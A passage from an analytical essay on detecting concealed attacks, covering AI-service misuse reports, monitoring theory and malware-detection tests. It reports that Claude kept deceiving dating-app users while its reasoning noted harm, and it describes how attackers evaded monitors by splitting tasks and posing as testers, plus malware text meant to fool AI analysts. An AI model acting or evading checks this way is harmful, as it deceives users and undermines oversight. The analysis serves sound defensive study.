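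Both sides regard data as scarce and vulnerable to deliberate corruption, doubt that a model can foresee the impulses of individual leaders, and want people to make the final judgement. Brenner accepts that AI can lengthen warning by hours or days. The two sides differ on what prevents longer warning. Balakrishnan and colleagues blame many of the technical difficulties on poor data infrastructure, which governments could pay to improve. Ideally, they want detailed records of tens of thousands of conflicts and other instability events, but most collections have at best a few hundred samples. AI models have improved since their study, but better models do not increase the number of past wars on record.

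Brenner's examples are weaker support for human judgement than they seem, because people made the mistakes over Cuba, Pearl Harbor and the Suez Canal. An analyst with a model might have done better. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that generative AI is less prone to human cognitive biases and could propose scenarios that analysts have not considered. Such scenarios would have been useful to someone convinced that an Egyptian attack had to begin from the air. But a list of scenarios has limited value if leaders dismiss the right one, as they did with Jericho Wall.

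The prospects may be different in computer security. *Deception and Detection* argues that AI automation will help defenders more than attackers, because attacking a network requires creative deception. But *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* argues that military methods for exposing deception, which assume that the deceiver leaves inconsistencies or imitates physical reality imperfectly, transfer poorly to computer networks. The analysts most trained in these methods may therefore be the least prepared for deception on networks.

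### Resilience in practice

If some attacks will arrive without a usable warning, a society can prepare to lose less from them. A company can restrict each account to the files its owner needs and separate its networks, so an intruder in one cannot move freely into the others. Offline copies let it recover destroyed data. A hospital can keep a generator and a reserve of medicines without knowing whether a storm, a strike or an attack will interrupt its supplies.

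These measures work whether or not anyone recognises the attacker. Suppose an undetected intruder with access to everything causes a loss of 100, and a detected intruder causes none. The table shows the average loss per intrusion.

| What the intruder can reach | Detector catches 80% | New disguise lowers this to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 90 |
| One-fifth of it | 4 | 18 |

With access restricted, the company loses less when its detector has almost failed than it would lose with open access and a good detector.

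Restricting access can also help deter intruders. In the earlier example, no inspection rate could deter a violator when each inspection had only a 5 per cent chance of success. If restricting access cuts the violator's gain from 1 to 0.2 and the loss if caught stays at 9, inspecting 44 per cent of cases is enough.

Copple applies similar reasoning to military planning. In one planning session, US officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning of war and left without agreeing. Copple recommends plans that do not require such a warning. Under these plans, leaders respond to an adversary's posture and readiness while its intentions are still uncertain. For Israel in 1973, this might have meant keeping enough troops at the canal to hold out until the reserves arrived.

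Early action can also be dangerous, because an opponent may mistake a precautionary deployment for preparation for an attack, and the opponent's reaction can then seem to confirm the original fear. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, suggests asking before acting on an AI-enabled warning whether others will see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off later options. Moving a fleet may raise all of these concerns, while checking backups or quietly putting staff on call raises few of them.

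### Costs and irreversible harm

Resilience costs money even in years without an attack. Suppose a measure would reduce the loss from an attack by 80 units, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 per cent. The measure saves 0.8 units a year on average, so it is a poor investment if it costs more than that. This calculation requires an estimate of the attack's probability, which is hardest to make for an emerging threat. Planners who cannot predict an attack therefore still have to judge which dangers justify spending.

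This objection is weaker against measures that serve several purposes. A backup is useful after a fire or an employee's mistake as well as after an attack, so its value does not depend on one uncertain estimate. A vaccine stockpile against a single disease or a permanent garrison on one border is harder to justify. Restrictions on access have a less visible drawback, which is that honest employees lose time whenever they need a file they cannot open.

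Recovery also helps little when nothing can reverse the harm. A company can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it cannot make a stolen design secret again. Spare hospital beds may save many victims of a deliberately released disease, but not those who die before they reach one. Restricting access remains useful against such harms because it can prevent them. But some people need access to dangerous materials or secret files to do their jobs, and if one of them intends harm, somebody still has to notice in time to prevent it.

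## How much of a real attack stays visible

Optimists about detection and people who think it has a ceiling disagree about how much of a working attack stays visible. Records of real campaigns test both views. Some of the most detailed records come from computer networks and AI services, which keep logs that investigators can reread once they know what happened.

### What 832 banned accounts did

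Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, keeping only ones with enough detail to analyse. They summarised how each account had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and matched those uses to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's *tactics*, the purposes that techniques serve, such as gaining access or stealing data.

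The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the points because multiplying them would have given zero whenever one of the three was missing, and they wanted a user who had built working malware to score high even without a known victim.

The median account used 16 techniques. The number of techniques was a poor guide to danger because its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, which means it accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Technical skill was a similarly poor guide, with a correlation of 0.28 once the researchers had removed skill from the score's calculation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16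 techniques on average and the most skilled only about 20, because AI can now perform the difficult ones for anybody.

The choice of techniques was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Extracting stored passwords was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Attackers use these techniques once they are inside a network, and an intruder who avoids them gains access to less of it. This supports the optimists only modestly, because ten points is a small difference on a scale of 100 and the other 778 accounts did not show the strongest marker, moving between machines.

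The marker may also be becoming less useful. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, as less skilled attackers began to use AI inside victims' networks. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Anthropic designed the score, and the points for impact can reflect information that investigators learned only afterwards, which a monitor deciding whether to intervene would not yet have. The sample is a bigger problem because it consists of accounts that Anthropic caught. Someone who made three discreet requests is unlikely to be among them, so the median of 16 techniques may be too high for attackers in general.

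Selection could also have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic mostly catches accounts that are obviously dangerous or conspicuous because they try many techniques, the data will include few accounts that try few techniques and aren't obviously dangerous. Without those accounts, the number of techniques and the risk will look less closely related than they are.

### An espionage campaign run by AI

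One actor in the study, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, reached the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how this group, which the company believes works for the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

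The group's range of techniques was unremarkable. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

The group stood out for how it combined the techniques. Its operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and used the results to decide what to do next. Claude ran the commands itself, mostly with ordinary open-source security tools, and did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination, so an analyst who records the campaign technique by technique leaves out its most dangerous feature.

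Splitting the attack into jobs also helped hide it, because each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators claimed to be security firm employees testing defences. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack, in mid-September 2025, because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic noticed the group through its sustained activity, which a group attacking 30 organisations at once cannot easily give up, so this case supports the optimists. The rapid stream of requests was also evidence, but weak evidence by itself, because honest programmers also leave AI agents running for hours. At its peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which human hackers could not have matched. (Anthropic first announced thousands of requests per second, but corrected the error the next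 day.)

Anthropic does not report when the campaign began or how much activity triggered detection. A more patient group with a single target might have produced a thirtieth of the activity, and nobody outside the company can judge whether that would have been detected. Even with 30 targets, the campaign was not detected until some intrusions had succeeded.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

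*Distillation* means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A typical request asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which an honest customer might also ask.

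Anthropic countered this dilution by linking the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own systems.

A short calculation shows why linking helps so much. Suppose the requests from one account are only 1.1 times as likely if a rival is copying the model as they are in ordinary use. On its own, such an account is hardly worth a second look. But if the monitor knows that 100 accounts belong together, and each contributes independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is

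$$1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800$$

It is hard to know which 100 accounts to combine. Copiers often buy access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those from unrelated customers. In such cases, a shared payment method may identify the reseller but not who sent the requests.

The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published seven months later, are much larger.

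| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

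Some of this growth may come from better detection, but the figures show how much an adversary can take before a monitor stops it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, because banning them one at a time achieves little.

A seventh company, SenseTime, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors that had collected other people's exchanges with Claude. Those exchanges came from real users with their own purposes, so even a perfect reading would not have revealed who would later buy them.

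These accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it names and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind them. However, Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

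Copying a model requires a great many exchanges, which gives a monitor something to find. A deception that is complete in each conversation is harder to detect. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked with these characters, and the studio had told them that everyone on the apps was human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and the fraud was not visible inside any exchange. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned possible harm to the user, but the reply stayed in character. Evidence of the deception lay outside the conversations, for instance in documents showing that the apps behaved differently while app stores reviewed them.

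### Intruders who use the victim's own tools

CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a warning on 7 February about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. The warning came with guidance on finding intruders who "live off the land", meaning they use administrative tools already installed on the victim's system and so leave little malware for a signature to match.

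According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a Chinese state-sponsored group broke into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Before breaking in, it studied each victim's staff and their habits. Once inside, it worked mainly through valid accounts, and in some cases it may have avoided using them outside normal working hours, when a login would have looked odd. It deleted selected logs. It kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

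Yet the intruders typically followed the same pattern from one victim to the next, and they kept returning to copy the central database that holds an organisation's account names and encoded passwords. At one victim they probably copied it from three servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. An old copy gradually loses its value as passwords change and accounts close, so an intruder who depends on valid accounts practically has to keep copying the database.

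An attacker who copies a database three times is easier to notice when administrators rarely copy it for innocent reasons, such as backups. If administrators make ten copies over the same period, somebody can check all thirteen, but if they make a thousand, the attacker's three are hard to spot.

American agencies believe that Volt Typhoon wants to be in position to disrupt essential services if a crisis or war breaks out, so it has no reason to hurry. After taking passwords, it does almost nothing for long periods. The square-root law could stretch the theft of 1,000 files over many years, but it hardly hinders an intruder who needs to act only a few times a year.

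Some malware now also carries text meant to convince AI analysts that it is harmless. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) found that the best attempts succeeded in only about 35 per cent of test runs and that such text is always detectable.

Hiding from one monitor can also create evidence for another. Anthropic observed a Russian-speaking espionage group using Claude to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild any program they detected. The rebuilt program might then go unnoticed on a victim's computer, but the group did the rebuilding on Anthropic's service, where Anthropic could see it. A group that runs an AI model on its own machines would not expose this work.

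### How long intruders stay and who finds them

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the victims. In its 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). That median covers very different attackers. Criminals who want a ransom move fast and soon reveal themselves, but the median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained jobs under false identities.

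Intruders stayed longest in cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives them hidden access through equipment such as network appliances, which often cannot run ordinary monitoring software. These cases lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover an intrusion this long, they have records of less than a quarter of it and usually cannot establish how the intruder got in or what the intruder took.

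The victim's own staff or systems were the first to find evidence in 52 per cent of all cases, compared with 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders gave the first warning in 34 per cent. Attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14 per cent, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. Attackers who wanted the victim to know therefore help keep the overall median short, so it overstates how well monitors detect attackers who want to stay hidden.

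Mandiant thinks the increase in the median from 11 to 14 days probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so it does not have to mean that monitoring got worse. The median also rises when an organisation searches old records and successfully uncovers a year-old intrusion. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who leads Mandiant's consulting business, suggests another reason, that attackers are getting better at evading defences. This could be true alongside Mandiant's explanation.

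AI companies also benefit from outside help. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The operator used Claude every day to prepare material for a radio station in the capital, Bangui, and most of it looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic's systems had processed the requests, but the company learned their purpose from someone who knew the people involved.

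All these durations come from intrusions that someone eventually discovered, and if undiscovered intrusions outnumber those, the median intrusion is still undiscovered.

### What the missing cases would settle

Every campaign described here left traces, including those of well-resourced state groups. This is evidence that even capable adversaries cannot routinely hide everything, but it is weaker than it seems, because a campaign that left no trace would be missing from the records however common such campaigns were. Some traces also led to discovery too late, after intrusions had succeeded, after millions of exchanges or after years of access.

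The long intrusions are also weaker evidence for a ceiling than they first appear, because many organisations had no monitoring software on the devices the intruders used or had already deleted the relevant logs. New sensors and longer storage could fix much of that. The dating apps are better evidence for one, because even the full text of a conversation would not have exposed the fraud.

Early records from intrusions discovered late would help show whether the monitor missed the evidence or the sensors didn't record enough of it. Investigators could mix these records, unlabelled, with records from networks without intruders and ask analysts to pick out the intrusions. If the analysts succeed, the records contained evidence that the monitor failed to use. If they do no better than chance, that suggests the sensors didn't record enough to reveal the intrusions, although a better method might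 still find something the analysts missed.

A list of attacks exposed without the monitor's help, for example through an arrest or a defector, would address the other gap. The share that the monitor had already flagged would indicate its detection rate without relying on its own detections, although these attacks may be unusual. The radio operation in Bangui would count as a miss.

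## What a detector can learn from threats it has seen only in part

A detector trained on past cases learns mostly from threats that someone caught. Optimists expect what it learns to apply to new or undetected threats, because harmful acts have a lot in common. Sceptics reply that caught threats are the wrong sample to learn from.

### How missed threats become harmless examples

A bank that investigates only the payments its system flags records the rest as harmless without checking them, unless a customer complains. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone learns its outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have known about a version of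 it since at least 1983. It arises because doctors reach a definite diagnosis only for the patients they choose to test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in research on financial auditing, content moderation, policing and wildlife conservation.

Suppose a monitor sees 10,000 cases a year, of which 100 are threats. Fifty of the threats are visible, and only 10 harmless cases resemble them. The other 50 are hidden, and 100 harmless cases look just like them. In the first year, a hand-written rule flags all 60 visible-looking cases and, more or less by luck, 30 of the 150 hidden-looking ones. Investigators check these 90 cases and find 60 threats, 50 visible and 10 hidden. The remaining 40 hidden threats are recorded as harmless.

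The monitor then trains a detector on the records, which show harm in 50 of the 60 visible-looking cases (83 per cent) but in only 10 of the 150 hidden-looking ones (7 per cent). A third of the hidden-looking cases actually involve harm. If the detector raises an alarm only above 10 per cent, it flags none of these cases in the second year. Investigators therefore find no hidden threats, and a detector retrained on that year's records gives hidden-looking cases a score of zero.

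| | Year 1, hand-written rule | Year 2, first retraining | Year 3, second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of hidden-looking cases | none | 7% | 0% |
| Visible threats caught | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hidden threats caught | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Detection rate according to the records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True detection rate | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The second retraining loses no further threats, but it does more lasting damage. Before it, hidden-looking cases scored 7 per cent, and the monitor could have recovered them by lowering its threshold. Now they score zero, and the detector no longer distinguishes them from the 9,790 ordinary cases. All this happens even if no adversary reacts to the detector.

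The third-year detector flags all 50 recorded threats and 10 harmless cases, so it agrees with the records in 9,990 of 10,000 cases, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Its true accuracy is 99.4 per cent, even though it misses half of the threats. A better detector that flagged every hidden-looking case would catch all 100 threats, but it would look worse because all 150 additional alarms would count as false when checked against the records.

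Statisticians can correct for selective labels if they know how investigators chose their cases, but often they do not. For example, an inspector may have boarded a ship because the captain sounded nervous on the radio, and nobody recorded this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that adjusting for unrecorded information is infeasible when it influenced past decisions and is also related to the outcome.

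*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to investigate must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being investigated. After the first retraining, the hidden kind has no chance of being investigated, so the second assumption fails. The third year's records are consistent with any number of missed threats from 0 to 9,940, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 100 per cent.

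In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This is reasonable if consistent experts are usually right, but it is risky against concealment, because a good disguise leads experts to agree on the wrong answer.

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases. In the example, 50 of the 9,940 unflagged cases are threats, so the monitor would have to check about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Investigators would also have to recognise it as a threat.

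### Labelled threats and unlabelled cases

A monitor can at least stop treating uninvestigated cases as harmless. *Positive-unlabelled learning* does this by training on confirmed threats and a large remainder that may contain both threats and harmless cases. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, reports that most methods assume the confirmed threats are a random sample of all threats.

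Under this assumption, the correction is simple. Let $c$ be the share of all threats that carry a label. A case with features $x$ carries a label only if it is a threat and someone has confirmed it, so the probability of a label is $c$ times the probability of a threat. Dividing by $c$ gives

$$\Pr(\text{threat}\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(\text{label}\mid x)}{c}$$

a result that *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) credits to Elkan and Noto. If a monitor confirms half of all threats regardless of kind, and 10 per cent of some group of cases carry labels, then 20 per cent of the group are threats.

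Concealment violates the assumption, because well-hidden threats are less likely to be labelled. In the first year of the example, $c$ is 0.6, and the formula puts the share of threats at 11 per cent among hidden-looking cases, a third of the true figure, and at 139 per cent among visible-looking cases. The error is easy to see here because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, but it may be less obvious in real data. For example, the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned are unlikely to be a random sample of all malicious users.

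A weaker assumption is that a threat's chance of being labelled can depend on its recorded features. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, call this much more realistic. If these chances are known, the monitor can weight each labelled threat by 1 divided by its chance. In the first year, one in five hidden threats was labelled, so the 10 confirmed ones count as 50, which is the correct number. In the second year, there are no confirmed hidden threats to weight.

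Teisseyre and colleagues also provide a quick statistical test of whether the labelled threats are a random sample of all threats. But no test on these data can detect a kind of threat that never receives a label, because the data would be identical if every case of that kind were harmless.

The monitor must also estimate $c$. It can label a small random sample, which is again the costly audit, or make a further assumption, such as that some combination of features occurs only in threats. The share of such cases with a label then equals $c$. Clumsy threats may well provide such a combination, but monitors catch clumsy threats more often than others. The estimate of $c$ is then too high, so the monitor underestimates how many threats it missed.

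Another option, which *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) calls irreducibility, is to assume that the distribution of harmless activity is not a mixture that contains the distribution of threats. Attackers who mimic harmless activity try to make this assumption false.

### Looking for whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection needs no confirmed threats, but few network operators were using it when Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World* in 2010, despite a great deal of research on it. Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things it has never seen. A spam filter, for instance, learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail.

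An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic. This is enough in a "closed world", where the training data cover everything normal. In real networks the training data don't, because traffic volume, connection length and the mix of programs vary enormously, and harmless oddities are common.

Sommer and Paxson add that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. Recommending the wrong book does a shop almost no harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Researchers also had little public data for evaluating their detectors, and the most popular datasets were about ten years old.

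They recommended choosing a specific kind of attack, keeping the task narrow and understanding why the detector works, rather than giving up machine learning. This is sensible, but it loses much of machine learning's original appeal, which was the prospect of catching attacks nobody had thought of.

### When unfamiliar cases are learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 paper on whether such failures reflect poor methods or a limit on every method. Their learner trains only on familiar data and must then recognise unfamiliar data mixed with familiar data. They call the task *learnable* if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow, for every permitted kind of unfamiliar data.

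Threat detection is not learnable from ordinary examples alone if the threats can be of any kind. Suppose ordinary payments range from $1 to $100. In one world, all fraudulent payments are for $60, and in another they are all for $5,000. The best detectors for the two worlds differ, but a learner that sees only ordinary payments gets the same training data in both, so it cannot work out which detector is best, however much data it has.

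Fang and colleagues prove that the task can be impossible to learn for detectors of limited complexity, even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result and disprove one of the earlier paper's conjectures. They show that the task can remain impossible even when the detector is unrestricted and the amount of training data needed is allowed to differ from case to case. This is because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a new case that falls into a gap may be either an unseen example of a familiar kind or something unfamiliar.

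Garov and Chaudhuri also give conditions under which the task is learnable. One is that unfamiliar cases lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. The detector then accepts a case if it is within $\tau$ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the range of familiar cases. Another is that familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap and one of the two groups has a probability density that changes smoothly.

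This kind of distance is plausible when unfamiliar data arise by accident, as when a medical program trained on chest X-rays receives a photograph of a cat. But when a fraudster imitates ordinary customers by charging $60, the charge is well within $\tau$ of ordinary payments. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a monitor will detect mimicry, although they also don't show that a particular detector will miss a particular threat. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, which is close to Sommer and Paxson's advice.

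### Testing on malware that came later

Researchers know when each file first appeared, so they can measure how well a detector recognizes new malware by training it on older files and testing it on newer ones. Many earlier studies instead split their files at random, so close variants of the same program ended up in both the training and the test data.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They scored two well-known detectors by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. With the apps split at random between training and testing, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32.

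An unrealistic mix of apps can hide this drop. When 90 per cent of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even though they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. But a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, compared with only 0.18 if 10 per cent of the apps were malicious.

More recent tests show similar drops. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), several methods' average accuracy at naming the type of Android malware fell from 75 per cent with random splits to 56 per cent with time-ordered ones. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports a fall from 45 to 21 per cent in naming malware families. In that study, 17 to 18 per cent of test files had a near-copy in the training data under random splits, compared with 2 per cent under the time-ordered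 split. Part of that drop therefore comes from removing copies rather than from changes in malware. Naming a family is also harder than deciding whether a file is malicious.

Detectors can also pick up accidental differences between collections. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) found that a program's apparent compilation year was enough to rank a malicious file above a harmless one 83 per cent of the time. They removed such clues before testing.

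Retraining helps with drift but does not remove it. An extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Adding another kind of malware to the training data does not always help either. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), detectors did much worse on a collection with a different mix of files, and adding that collection to the training data made them worse on a third collection.

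### Files that no antivirus product recognised

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger and newer test. Its dataset covers 3.2 million files submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A standard classifier trained on files from the first 52 weeks and tested on those from the last 12 detected 94.48 per cent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so a few weeks of drift did little harm.

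The researchers also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first but at least five flagged in a repeat scan a month or more later. Another test used 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the alarm threshold drops to catch more threats.

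| Malicious files tested | Share of the test that was malicious | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Challenge set | 2% | 0.57 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because correct alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms when threats are rarer. The other two rows show that this classifier had more trouble with evasive malware than with new malware. It did far better on malware from new families than on the challenge files, even though the new-family malware was rarer in its test than the challenge files were in theirs. The challenge files also came from all 64 weeks, so many were no newer than the training data.

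Yet the challenge set contains only files that were eventually detected. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on the later scan, and they discarded uncertain files. Any malicious program that still evaded every product after a month would therefore have entered the data as a benign example, like the hidden threats in the worked example, and nobody knows how many did.

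### Whether large pretrained models carry over to new threats

Optimists hope that large language models will depend less on a monitor's own records. These models are trained on a great deal of text about how programs steal passwords or hide from administrators, so they might recognise these acts in a program unlike any the monitor has caught.

The best evidence for this comes from *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reports of what programs did when run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer used to observe them. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 detection rules from the reports on 4,307 malicious programs from the first month of their data. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that worked and raised no false alarm on 7,006 harmless programs from the same month. Their full system takes a majority vote among these rules, a standard classifier and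 the language model's own verdict.

A year later, without retraining, the system still had an F1 score of 0.975, while the standard classifier's score had fallen from 0.975 to 0.91. Saul and colleagues attribute this to the rules' focus on behaviour, so the result also supports watching the features that a threat needs.

One reason for doubt is that the malware dates from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini may have read about it during training. Saul and colleagues report comparable results on malware from 2026, but they did not test new harmless programs, so the false-positive rate on current software is unknown.

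Two other studies support the optimists. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares a program's code with similar code from known files. Over about 18 months, its F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.951, while a standard classifier's fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The detector in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) was 98 per cent accurate on a test with 959 malicious software packages, all published after its language model's training data ended.

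The language models do much worse on their own. Gemini detected 96.2 per cent of malware from the sandbox reports but also flagged 8.8 per cent of harmless programs, far too many for routine use. Basciano and colleagues describe a study in which an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged programs from their code with an accuracy of 80.1 per cent, against 98.5 per cent for a conventional classifier. On samples from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was only 64.2 per cent.

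Basciano and colleagues' own experiments suggest that much of the success still comes from labelled malware. They gave 13 pretrained models a description of each file and asked whether it was malicious. Depending on the model, they scored a malicious file higher than a harmless one between 40 and 86 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50. After training on labelled files, the main model reached 99.4 per cent, but a conventional classifier given the basic facts about each file, without any language model, reached 99.0.

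The trained detector continued to perform well over nine later months, but it caught only about 55 per cent of the malware from another collection at the same threshold. That malware dated from 2017, before the training data, so the low detection rate was due to the different source rather than to newer threats. Testing only on later files from the usual supplier could miss this weakness.

All these tests use malware that somebody eventually identified. They are fairly good evidence that pretrained models help with new threats but much weaker evidence about threats nobody has caught.

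A language model that raises too many false alarms could still help a monitor choose which unflagged cases to investigate. In the worked example, a model with Gemini's error rates would select about 920 of the 9,940 unflagged cases, including 48 of the 50 hidden threats. A random selection of the same size would include about five. Each hidden threat found this way would also give the next detector a correctly labeled example. The advantage over random selection would shrink if the disguise also worked on the language model, and vanish if the model selected hidden threats no more often than harmless cases.

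## Whether a hardened detector withstands the next disguise

The malware in the tests above was new, but nobody wrote it to beat the detector under test, as an adaptive adversary would. If the monitor hardens its detector against one disguise, the adversary can look for another. Supporters of the contest view expect each round of hardening to give some protection against future disguises, while sceptics expect it to stop only those the monitor has already met.

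The outcome of an experiment on this question depends heavily on whether the designers or the attackers act last. A detector looks strong if its designers retrain it after every attack and the experiment ends there, but weak if attackers have plenty of time with the finished version. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most of 12 published defences for language models failed against attackers who adapted to them.

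### Finding hidden AI training

Some proposals for governing AI would limit or register the largest training runs, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data. An inspector would have to distinguish training from *inference*, the everyday use of a finished model, which runs on the same chips (GPUs). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether an inspector could do this using nine readings that the chips already provide. These readings, taken once a second, include power draw, temperature and memory use, but don't reveal the model or its data.

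The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs. Their detector combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings from the last 30 seconds. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time.

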